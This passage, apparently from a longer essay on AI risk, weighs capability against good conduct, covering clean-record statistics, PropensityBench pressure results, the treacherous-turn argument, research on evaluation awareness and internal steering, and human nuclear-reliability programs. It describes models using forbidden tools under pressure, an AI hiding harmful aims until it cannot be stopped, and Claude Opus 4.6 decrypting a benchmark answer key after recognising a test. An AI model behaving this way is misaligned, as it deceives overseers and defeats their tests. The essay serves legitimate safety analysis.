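They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, since she will break a few bones if she falls now and may die if she falls later. Their argument about AI has four premises:

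1. A safety failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. AI is expected to be more powerful at its first failure with safety measures than without them.
4. If an action is expected to make things worse, people shouldn't take it.

Together these premises imply that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. They don't apply the argument to every kind of safety measure, since some, such as sterilising a scalpel, don't help anyone build a more dangerous tool.

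Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One comes from optimists, who reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires precision that causing damage does not. If AI helps with safety, its protective and destructive powers may stay balanced on average, but a brief imbalance could still be catastrophic.

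Others propose mitigation, which means limiting the damage from a failure, as a net under a climber would. Cappelen and colleagues think mitigation faces the same obstacles, and add that some damage, such as loss of life, is irreversible. They concede that fixing handles to the rock might be a good idea, because the climber could use them both to climb and to slow a fall.

The "holists" say the first failure is the wrong thing to minimise. They argue that people might learn more from a serious failure than from a minor one, or that AI's benefits might outweigh even a terrible failure. They also give an example. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. If it is saved, the first place destroyed is the larger town, but people should obviously still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues accept this about the terrorist but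 doubt that anyone could be as certain about AI. They note that saving people from earlier failures might bring the final disaster closer, because AI that seems safe attracts more funding.

A second invented example shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose a failure would do harm D in the first year, that this harm would grow by 20% a year, and that we count only the first failure within ten years. If the chance of failure is 50% a year, the expected harm is about 1.24D. Cutting the chance to 25% a year raises the expected harm to about 1.63D, because failures come later and do more damage. So safety work can increase expected harm even when failure within the period is not certain. But cutting the chance to 1% a year lowers the expected harm to about 0.24D, because there will probably be no failure in those ten years.

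But if the sum goes on forever, the 1% case becomes worse than the 50% case, because the chance of having avoided failure shrinks more slowly than the harm grows. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether developers can keep the chance of failure very low and whether the danger ever stops growing.

The third premise can also be challenged, because safety measures lead to a more powerful system at the first failure only if developers respond to them by building or deploying more powerful systems. A developer that improved its safeguards while holding capability constant would make failure less likely and no more harmful. In practice, developers often expand what a system may do once it has behaved well, so the argument is a useful warning about that response. But it gives no reason to avoid safety work on a system that already exists and will not become more powerful.

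### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

One objection to multiplying probability by harm is that a large enough harm can justify anything. Suppose someone claims that a new spreadsheet program has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending humanity, and that extinction would prevent a quadrillion future lives. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so banning the program seems justified. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* makes this objection to talk of extinction from AI. Once extinction enters the calculation, almost any sacrifice to avoid it seems tolerable, even though an outcome's severity is little evidence of its probability.

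The objection is right about the spreadsheet. Banning it might also have a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing an invention that would have saved humanity, and nobody can tell which chance is larger. With probabilities this small, the answer depends on which remote possibilities someone happened to mention.

But people who worry about AI usually claim much higher odds. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10% to 20%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calls any such figure a wild guess and considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Other estimates are lower but not tiny. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study in which skilled forecasters and other experts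 put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century at 0.38%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity at 2.1%. The AI forecasters that Harford describes put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. With a world population of about 8 billion, a 0.38% chance of extinction is an expected loss of around 30 million lives, not counting future generations.

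It would be a mistake to rely heavily on any of these figures. *We’re all going to die?*, an essay on AI and international relations, points out that such percentages express confidence and are not like lottery odds, because there are no past cases to calculate them from. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that the numbers don't come from any validated method and make vague intuitions look rigorous. But they grant that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

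This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to justify a costly policy with a particular probability of extinction, but less of a problem for comparing systems. System B stays riskier than System A unless System B's chance of an attempt is less than a five-hundredth of the stated figure, and H in that example is $1 billion, not the end of humanity. Someone who wants to avoid being swayed by tiny probabilities can rely only on conclusions that hold across the whole range of reasonable estimates.

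### Capability is not power

A system that knows how to shut down a power grid can't do so without access to the grid. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make a broad case for treating AI like earlier transformative technologies, such as electricity. They don't deny that its effects could be enormous. But as *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains, they reject the assumption that a more capable model is automatically a more powerful one, and they look for safety mainly in institutions, incentives and regulation. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not overcome them by improving its own design.

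The AI researcher Toby Walsh makes a similar point about a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns all matter into paperclips. The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* reports that he thinks the story wrongly equates intelligence with power. In his view, such a system would run into planning permissions, lawsuits and public opposition long before it could remake the planet.

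This objection is valid against any estimate that infers a catastrophe directly from a test score. As the biology trial illustrates, high scores on written tests may not lead to success in a laboratory.

Capability still belongs in the estimate, partly because some capabilities are ways of getting access. A system that is good at breaking into computers can reach places without permission, and planning laws won't slow it down. Physical isolation helps but can fail. Walsh himself cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges after someone introduced it on a USB drive. People can also provide whatever the system lacks. The electricity company gives its system access to the network to get repairs done, and someone misusing a system may bring money, equipment and stolen passwords.

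The obstacles to useful work may also be greater than the obstacles to harm. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk, Narayanan says many bottlenecks lie between rising capability and its effects, good or bad, especially for anyone trying to integrate AI into the economy and get something useful from it. A hospital that adopts an AI system needs it to work with its records, staff and legal duties, while someone who wants to shut the hospital down needs far less to go right. Making a biological weapon is harder than shutting down a hospital, so the strength of the objection depends on the kind of harm.

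Narayanan and Kapoor's own guide says that many limits on AI systems are, *and should be*, external. Maintaining those limits requires knowing which capabilities they must withstand.

### Tracing the pathway

Breakthrough Journal's essay, by two longtime critics of apocalyptic claims about the environment, asks people who predict catastrophe to show how it would happen. It also asks analysts to examine the assumptions behind seemingly precise numbers. The essay accepts that AI creates real risks, but argues that the debate has paid too much attention to extinction and too little to the more obvious danger that people will misuse AI.

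Breakthrough Journal criticizes, among other work, a 2025 RAND study of extinction scenarios. According to the journal, RAND ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but considered extinction through climate manipulation plausible because an AI might secretly produce vast quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The journal asks why an AI able to take over that much industry in secret couldn't also make more warheads. This is a good objection because it shows that the study's conclusion depends on assuming the AI has that much power in one scenario but not in the other.

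Homeland Security News Wire gives an example of a better approach, which is to take a possible catastrophe seriously and then check whether its mechanism would work. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it, and found that it could not.

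AI catastrophe is harder to check in this way because it has no single mechanism. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts can't list all the large-scale harms whose probabilities they would need to estimate, and that people tend to infer future risks only from past experience. They propose systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios before trying to quantify them. If they are right, failing to find a convincing pathway is weaker evidence of safety than it was in 1942.

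Arithmetic gives some support to both sides. A pathway with five steps, each with a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has, leads to catastrophe only about 3% of the time, which people forget when they hear a vivid story. But ten such pathways, if independent, would together give about a 27% chance of at least one catastrophe. Ruling out one pathway leaves the others. The estimate also depends on which pathways are listed and whether they are really independent, since they may share a weakness.

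Still, the possibility of unknown pathways can't replace evidence for known ones, because it could be raised equally against any new technology. Sienicki and Sienicki take catastrophic risk seriously but require a separate argument for each step: the initial failure, its spread, the failure of protective barriers and the loss of any chance to recover. For the substation system, analysts could do much of this today by testing whether the system can exploit the flaw, finding out who has access to the network and asking engineers how long repairs would take. For human extinction, they would also have to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail, which a test of the system's capabilities can't show.

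## What good conduct so far can show

In the risk formula, good conduct is mainly evidence about p, the chance that a system attempts harm on a given occasion. Suppose the electricity company's system has made 10,000 repairs without ever trying to damage anything. That record limits how high p could plausibly be, though less tightly than many people would guess, and only if the system wasn't waiting for a better opportunity.

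### What 10,000 clean trials rule out

If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual way to put an upper limit on p is to find the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, a million further uses would produce about 300 failures.

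The true number of failures may well be zero, but the record is compatible with anything up to about 300. Whether that is good enough depends on what a failure would be. The company could tolerate 300 clumsy repairs but not 300 attempted blackouts. System B, the more dangerous of the two invented systems in the previous section, had to attempt harm no more than once in 50 million tasks to be as safe as System A. Supporting that figure would take about 150 million clean trials. In general, a system that could do a thousand times as much damage needs a clean record a thousand times as long to support the same limit on expected harm. So capability matters even to someone who wants to judge systems by their conduct, because it determines how much good conduct they need to see.

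Trials are not independent when they repeat each other. If the 10,000 repairs covered only 100 kinds of fault, 100 times each, the company has learned a lot about those kinds and little about any others. For a flaw in the AI that shows up only with some kinds of fault, the effective n is closer to 100 than 10,000, so the upper limit is about 3%.

Running many copies of one system causes the same problem. Suppose 1,000 copies, one per substation, run for 100 days without a failure. That looks like 100,000 clean trials, which would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.003% per copy per day. But the copies have the same weights, so an unusual message in a software update could set off the same flaw in all of them. If such a message arrives on one day in a thousand, the true failure rate is 0.1%, more than 30 times the apparent limit, yet there is still about a 90% chance of 100 clean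 days. A thousand failures spread over several years would be a maintenance problem, but a thousand on the same day would cut power to the region.

The rule also assumes that future use resembles the trials. If 1% of real use involves a situation that never came up in the trials, such as an attacker giving the instructions, and the system fails half the time in that situation, a million uses will produce about 5,000 failures whatever the first 10,000 trials showed. The record also covers only the version tested, so a developer such as Anthropic needs to be careful when citing its earlier models' conduct in favour of a new one. The record also leaves out any failure that nobody notices. If the system quietly left a weakness in the control software, the company would count that repair as a clean trial.

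### Good conduct under pressure

PropensityBench, the benchmark by Sehwag and colleagues in which the safe tool keeps returning errors, gives some idea of how much conduct changes when circumstances do. It has 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which includes a system copying itself or acquiring resources. Each scenario runs once under each of six kinds of pressure, which makes 5,874 tasks.

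A model first receives the task without any pressure. If it doesn't use the harmful tool, it gets up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, ranging from automated notifications to messages from board members. For example, messages about time can move a deadline from more than six months away to less than an hour away. Other messages threaten to replace the model, offer it more influence, or tell it that hardly anyone is monitoring what it does. Whenever the model declines to continue, the next message arrives. Its score is the share of scenarios in which it used the harmful tool at least once, so lower is better.

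| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash are the most instructive pair. Someone who had seen only how they behaved without pressure would have judged them equally safe. Asking the models wouldn't have helped either, since on average they said in more than 99% of cases that the rules did not allow them to use the harmful tool.

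Some of the increase may not come from pressure. The model gets up to 12 turns at each of 13 levels, so the final score covers many more chances to fail than the first one. A model with a constant 3.7% chance of failing at each level would reach about 39% over 13 levels even if the messages had no effect. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored twice that, and many of the harmful choices came immediately after a pressure message (more than 90% of them for GPT-4o), which suggests that the messages mattered.

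The benchmark shows that good conduct in easy conditions can be a poor guide to conduct in hard ones. The 46.9% figure is not an estimate of how often models would do dangerous things in real use. The safe tool never works, so a model can only give up, keep trying or do harm, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

Sehwag and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by general ability. The correlation was only about 0.10, and they conclude that propensity is largely independent of general capability. With 12 models, a moderate relationship in either direction could easily produce a correlation that weak, so the result is better evidence against a strong relationship than for no relationship. It still counts against the hope that models will behave well simply by becoming more capable, and against the assumption that the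 most capable model must be the worst behaved.

### A system that waits

So far the trouble has been that tests may miss the conditions in which a system would misbehave. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a more worrying possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is that the system itself might choose those conditions. He called this the *treacherous turn*. As an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

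1. A system with harmful aims that understands its situation would expect people to correct it or shut it down if they discovered those aims.
2. While people can still do that, behaving well serves the system's aims.
3. So, during that period, it would behave much as a harmless system would.
4. So good conduct during that period may not show which of the two it is.
5. Once people can no longer stop the system, it has no further reason to behave well.

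Bostrom added that a trend of improving behavior could also mislead people. A system might become more cooperative as it became cleverer, because it better understood what its overseers wanted to see. Its developers could then cite a long series of improvements until the system turned against them.

Good conduct might not reveal a system's harmful aims, but only if the system has aims that extend beyond its current task, knows that people would object to them, can avoid giving itself away for a long time, and can recognise when it is safe to stop pretending. The argument doesn't show that any system has harmful aims. A system that hid such aims would also take a risk by waiting, because its developer may retrain or retire it before its opportunity comes. If it expected this, it might gamble on acting early, when people could still catch it.

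Bayes' rule, which also gave the formula for a failed capability test, shows how much these conditions matter. Let d be the probability, before looking at the record, that the system is badly disposed, meaning that it would cause serious harm given a good enough opportunity. Let c be the chance that a badly disposed system would have produced the same clean record. If a well-disposed system always behaves well, the probability that this one is badly disposed after all is

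dc / (dc + 1 − d).

Suppose the company starts with d at 10%. If a badly disposed system would slip once in every 1,000 repairs, then 10,000 repairs without a slip lower d to about 1 in 200,000, because such a system would almost certainly have slipped by then. If a badly disposed system would never slip during repairs, c is 1 and the same record leaves d at 10%. The record's value as evidence therefore depends on how a badly disposed system would have behaved.

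In practice, the company won't know which kind of bad system to worry about. Suppose the 10% consists of an 8% chance of a careless system, which slips once in 1,000 repairs, and a 2% chance of a patient one, which never slips. The clean record practically eliminates the careless system and leaves about a 2.2% chance of the patient one. Another million clean repairs would lower the 3/n limit further, but the probability of a treacherous turn would stay at about 2.2%. Only a different kind of evidence could lower it.

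Nobody has measured how high the floor is for today's systems, but there is some reason to think it is lower than the argument alone would suggest. In simulations, models use tools they have been warned not to use, and in 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of real companies during tests. Systems that misbehave this readily don't look like they are patiently hiding bad intentions, and a developer can learn a lot by watching them. Many bad dispositions also involve no plan. A model that has learned to cut corners will probably do so often, so a long clean record is good evidence that a model doesn't have this habit. But this evidence becomes less reassuring as systems get better at planning, concealment, and noticing when they are being tested.

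### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a system's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in real use, including ordinary conversations and coding sessions. The researchers asked each model up to five questions about a record, such as whether it seemed to come from someone with a genuine need or from someone assessing the model. For each model, they chose the questions that best showed its ability to tell tests from real use.

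Their measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect discrimination would score 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, putting the pair in the wrong order about one time in nine. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

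A system that misjudges whether it is being tested one time in nine could still behave well in nearly every test, because it wouldn't have to act on its best guess each time. It could misbehave only when it was nearly certain that the situation was real. It would miss many opportunities that way, but evaluators would rarely catch it.

These scores measure what a model recognises when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what it would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they didn't test. Recognition can also distort results in the opposite direction, since a model might misbehave in a simulation because it recognises that nobody will get hurt.

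Evaluators can also check whether models mention the test in their written reasoning, but the absence of a mention is only weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose weights are public. All six had internal activity that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations to some degree, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness. That percentage depends heavily on how researchers score the answers. A second AI model scored them from 0 to 3, and when the researchers switched to a scale from 0 to 100, the share of answers with some sign of awareness rose from about 3–6% to 57–67% for the trained versions of one model family. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that frontier models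 very rarely mentioned being in a test, and that they were probably sometimes aware without revealing it.

When a model says that it is being tested, evaluators can find it harder to draw conclusions from its behavior. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model had said this too often.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

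A model might recognise a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway, in which case the awareness would do no harm. The evidence on whether models do this is mixed.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly. According to Heidari and colleagues, some of its experiments isolated the effect of models' reasoning about being tested, and showed that this reasoning made covert actions less common. Some of the training's apparent benefit may therefore have come from models recognising tests rather than from better motives. Models also mentioned tests much more often after training that aimed only to make them more capable. If that is typical, a developer can weaken its evidence about a model's conduct through training that seems unrelated to conduct.

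Studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom, whose work Heidari and colleagues review, found that stated awareness was associated with safer behaviour across models, and that it caused one model, Kimi K2.5, to refuse more requests on a safety test. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements of awareness into models' reasoning and found only a limited effect on behaviour. A third group trained models on documents describing how evaluations are designed, and the models then scored as safer without stating that they were in a test.

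The results may differ because the studies used different models and looked at different behaviours. A model loses little by refusing a dubious request, so refusal may be the first behaviour to change when it detects signs of a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes more direct evidence from earlier work, in which altering the internal signs of test recognition changed how readily models complied with harmful requests. So test recognition does affect behaviour in at least some models, but nobody can assume how large the effect is in a model they haven't studied.

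Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has recognized that it was being tested and acted on that. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require difficult web searches, the model twice failed to find the answer honestly, inferred that it was in an evaluation, worked out which one, and decrypted the answer key. It tried the same thing unsuccessfully 16 more times. Without anyone asking it to, the model used several of the skills that a treacherous turn would need, although this happened on a tiny share of the 1,266 questions and the model was cheating, not hiding a dangerous aim.

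### What the sceptics say

Some researchers think people have read far too much into results like these. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique by 12 researchers at AISI, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The paper uses "scheming" to mean the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, which is what a treacherous turn involves.

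The ape researchers had wonderful anecdotes, such as the one about a chimpanzee called Washoe who signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his own chimpanzee's signing and analysed it systematically. He found that the trainers had been giving unconscious cues, and that the animal mostly strung signs together until it got what it wanted.

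Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers are making similar mistakes. One is relying on anecdotes, which people then repeat without the details. In a famous example, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind, but a researcher had suggested the site and did the browsing for the model. Studies also often lack a proper comparison. A widely cited paper on sandbagging found that models underperformed when researchers told them to, which any model that follows instructions would do.

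They also object to the stories that researchers put around their experiments. An experiment in which a model receives contradictory instructions about whether to shut down, and sometimes keeps running, sounds sinister. Nobody would worry if the instructions were about which dessert to recommend and the model sometimes picked the wrong one, although the experiment would have the same structure. They also think the language is often too strong. Saying that a model "knows" it is in a test because it can sort transcripts into tests and real use is, they argue, like saying that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes.

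This last criticism applies directly to *EvalDetectBench*, which also asks models to sort transcripts. It is less of a problem for experiments that change a model's awareness and then measure its behaviour, most of which appeared after the critique. PropensityBench also improves on the studies that Summerfield and colleagues criticise, because it has thousands of scenarios and compares different conditions. But the dessert objection still applies to it, since a model that gives in after a message from the board may be following its most senior instruction rather than showing a liking for harm. The blackout would be the same for the electricity company, but the remedy would be different, because the company could change who is allowed to give the system instructions.

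Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence about scheming because they take the risk seriously. They don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. They also consider the objection that propensity doesn't matter, because a model capable of scheming is already a significant risk. They agree that capability creates a risk even without propensity, but say the risk is "of a different order", because you can tell a fully compliant model what to do.

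Full compliance is a good answer where the worry is misalignment. If the substation system would do whatever the company told it, the company could tell it never to touch the power supply, and its capability to cause a blackout would be much less alarming. But a fully compliant system would also do what the contractor with a grudge told it. The risk would then come from the motives of whoever gives the instructions instead of the system's own, so how much compliance reduces the risk depends on who that is. The company would also have to establish that the system is compliant, largely by looking at its conduct.

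### Making good conduct stronger evidence

Under the Bayesian formula, a clean record is stronger evidence of good disposition when a badly disposed system would have been less likely to produce it, so evaluators need situations in which such a system would probably misbehave. The company could give the system an apparently unmonitored opportunity to keep control of a substation, make the safe way to finish a repair slow and frustrating, and vary who gives the orders. It should count how many different situations the system has faced, not just how many repairs it has made. Summerfield and colleagues would add a control condition so that the company could distinguish a harmful inclination from ordinary confusion.

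The situations also have to look real, because a perfect score should count for less if the test was obvious. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the new model write it instead. But Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced the last nine messages in this way, models' judgements still varied depending on which company's model had produced the original conversation. They recommend that developers publish evaluation-awareness scores beside their safety results to show how recognisable each test was.

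Better tests can't solve the whole problem, because they still depend on what the system chooses to do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". The alternative to testing behavior is to examine the model's internal workings.

Heidari and colleagues give an example of how this works. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts that were the same except for their framing. One prompt in each pair indicated that the model was talking to a real user (x⁺) and the other that it was talking to an evaluator (x⁻). A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, which we can write as a(x). The researchers averaged the differences:

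v = (1/16) Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)].

The result, v, is a direction in the model's internal activity that runs from "evaluator" to "real user". To assess a new prompt, they measured how far the model's activity lay along that direction. At the best layer, this measurement separated tests from real conversations with a score above 0.7 for every model, on the same scale where 0.5 is random guessing.

Researchers can also push the activity along the direction, which they call *steering*. When Heidari and colleagues pushed models towards "evaluator", most of them mentioned tests more often. The opposite push is more useful for judging conduct. If a model still behaves well in a test after researchers have suppressed its recognition of the test, its good behaviour probably didn't depend on that recognition. There is some evidence that this can work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition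 Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity to make it behave in a test as it did with real users.

These methods are still crude. A score just above 0.7 leaves many mistakes, and strong steering sometimes made one of the models return nothing. Outside researchers usually can't examine the internal activity of the most capable commercial models. Most importantly, detecting that a model has recognised a test doesn't show whether it has harmful aims. Those would be much harder to detect because nobody knows what they would look like inside a model.

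Even an imperfect internal check could reduce the risk that good conduct alone can't rule out. In the earlier example, a clean record left a 2.2% chance of a patient, badly disposed system. If an internal examination that detects 60% of such systems found nothing, the chance would fall to about 0.9%, assuming the examination never raised a false alarm about a good system. But the company would need evidence for the 60% figure. The obvious way to get it is to test the examination on models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide bad behaviour, but a system that learned to hide it without such training might do so differently.

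## The comparison with a human who holds comparable power

An engineer at a waterworks could poison a town. Most people know this, or would if they thought about it, and they drink the water anyway. They would find it odd to fear her more for being good at her job, because she keeps the water clean with the same knowledge she would need to contaminate it. They would worry much more if she had a grudge against the town.

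The argument from comparable human power builds on this habit. Its defenders can accept that capability helps people decide which questions to ask, but hold that it adds nothing once there are good answers about someone's motives, record and circumstances. They can also point out that a society that treated every dangerous skill as a threat would have no surgeons. If an AI system has the engineer's skills and a record as good as hers, anyone who fears the system but not the engineer needs to explain why.

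This fairly describes how most people think about a waterworks engineer, but it is less accurate for the people who come closest to being able to cause mass harm.

### How institutions treat people who could kill many

The US military uses its Personnel Reliability Program to decide who may work with nuclear weapons. The program's manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), sets the amount of scrutiny according to what a job would allow someone to do.

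| Access to weapons | Technical knowledge | Examples | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | People who modify weapons or maintain the systems that deliver them | Critical |
| Yes | No | Crane operators, crews of transport aircraft | Controlled |
| No | Not considered | Clerks, cooks | None |

Missile crews and bomber pilots are also in the critical category, which requires a Top Secret clearance, while the controlled category requires only a Secret one. The manual describes people in several critical jobs as those who "could cause damage, unauthorized activities, or unauthorized launch activities". In the terms used so far, their access is an affordance and their technical knowledge is a capability, and neither is evidence of bad character.

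Before anyone starts work, a certifying official interviews them and reviews their background investigation, personnel file and health records. The official must be satisfied that the person is dependable, emotionally stable and of sound judgement, and continues to monitor them after they start. Investigators repeat the background check every five years. All workers take drug tests, and those in some jobs take random polygraph tests. Workers must also report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, and let officials look at their police records and credit reports.

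An official can remove people from nuclear weapons work even if they have done nothing wrong. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), mandatory grounds for removal include ever having used a drug that could cause flashbacks, and the official's loss of confidence in the person. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* describes a similar scheme, which looks for people who are malicious or whose judgement could suffer because of illness or alcohol.

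Even people who pass all this may not do sensitive work alone. Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present, and each must be able to recognise if the other does something wrong. The Department of Defense won't pair two people who have only interim certification, because their background checks are incomplete. The rule also applies to officers with spotless records, so it isn't a judgement about anyone's character.

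Scientists who handle dangerous pathogens face a similar system. The US Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins, and the FBI does a security risk assessment of each person who wants access, checking for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal conviction. Laboratories must also assess a person's suitability before granting access to the most dangerous agents, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, and must keep assessing it afterwards. Airline pilots have medical examinations at least once a year and normally fly in pairs.

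When people have this much power, institutions take precautions before any misconduct, and they take more as the power grows. Applying the same standard to an AI system would therefore mean a lot of scrutiny. But these precautions also support the case for trust, since an official who is satisfied with a missile officer's character gives her access to the missiles.

The US president is a large exception. A president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, though officers must confirm that the order is authentic and can refuse an illegal one. The reliability manual covers only bodies within the Department of Defense, so presidents don't go through the interviews and tests that missile crews do. Voters choose presidents and Congress can remove them, but removal is much too slow to stop a launch that takes minutes.

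Many people find it frightening that a US president alone can order a nuclear strike, whoever is in office, and members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to require a declaration of war before a president could use nuclear weapons first. Someone who accepts the human comparison can say that the world lives with this arrangement, but it would be hard to argue that developers should copy it for AI.

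### Trust that failed and restraint that held

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for decades on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory and helped with the investigation. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011, a panel of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Some of his former colleagues doubt that he did it.

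If Ivins was guilty, his years of valuable work with anthrax had not revealed what he was capable of doing with it, which is a reason to be careful about trusting a good record. But he may have been innocent, and a suspect in someone else's crime partly because of his expertise and access, so the case also shows the danger of treating capability as evidence of guilt.

There is much less doubt about Germanwings Flight 9525. On 24 March 2015, the captain left the cockpit, and the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. Lubitz had a history of depression, and doctors had recently judged him unfit to work, but he hid this from the airline. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, and the stronger door also kept the captain from getting back in to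 stop Lubitz.

Stanislav Petrov's case is the opposite. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight on clouds had probably triggered the alarm.

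Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows whether his superiors would have retaliated if he had reported an attack. But he is a good example of what people hope for when they trust a human with part of a dangerous system. His equipment indicated an attack, which gave him a plausible reason to report one, but he used his own judgement and didn't.

These cases are famous because they are unusual, so they can't show how often trust fails. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, and pilots almost never crash on purpose. Good character and ordinary safeguards usually work for humans, as the comparison assumes. Whether they would work as well for AI systems depends on several possible differences between them and humans.

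### Acting alone

People who want to cause mass harm usually need help, and the people they ask may refuse, talk to the police or make mistakes. An AI system might be able to cause such harm without anyone's help.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a critical review of the argument that AI threatens human survival, Katja Grace (2022) explains why humans depend on each other so heavily. She compares a Stone Age genius, who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with an average person today, who can have drinks delivered from across the world. The modern person is more powerful because of what other people have discovered and built. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

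Grace uses this to argue that an AI system somewhat cleverer than a person couldn't overpower society. It would also depend on what others allowed it to do, and people might not give it money, legal rights or positions of influence. This argument is good if the system works alone with few tools. The argument is weaker if thousands of copies can do work that would otherwise need thousands of people, any of whom might refuse. Grace herself thinks AI systems will probably be better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating.

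Humans don't always need accomplices either. Lubitz locked the cockpit door and crashed the plane alone within minutes. Humans and AI systems do differ in how much they need accomplices, but the difference depends on the kind of harm and on how many copies of the AI are running.

### Familiar motives

People know a lot about human motives because they share them and have thousands of years of experience with other people's anger, greed and loyalty. *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith's philosophical essay about trust and control, lists some of what humans have in common: bodies, genes, the basic design of their minds and the way they absorb a culture. An AI system may produce the same sentences as a trustworthy engineer for different reasons.

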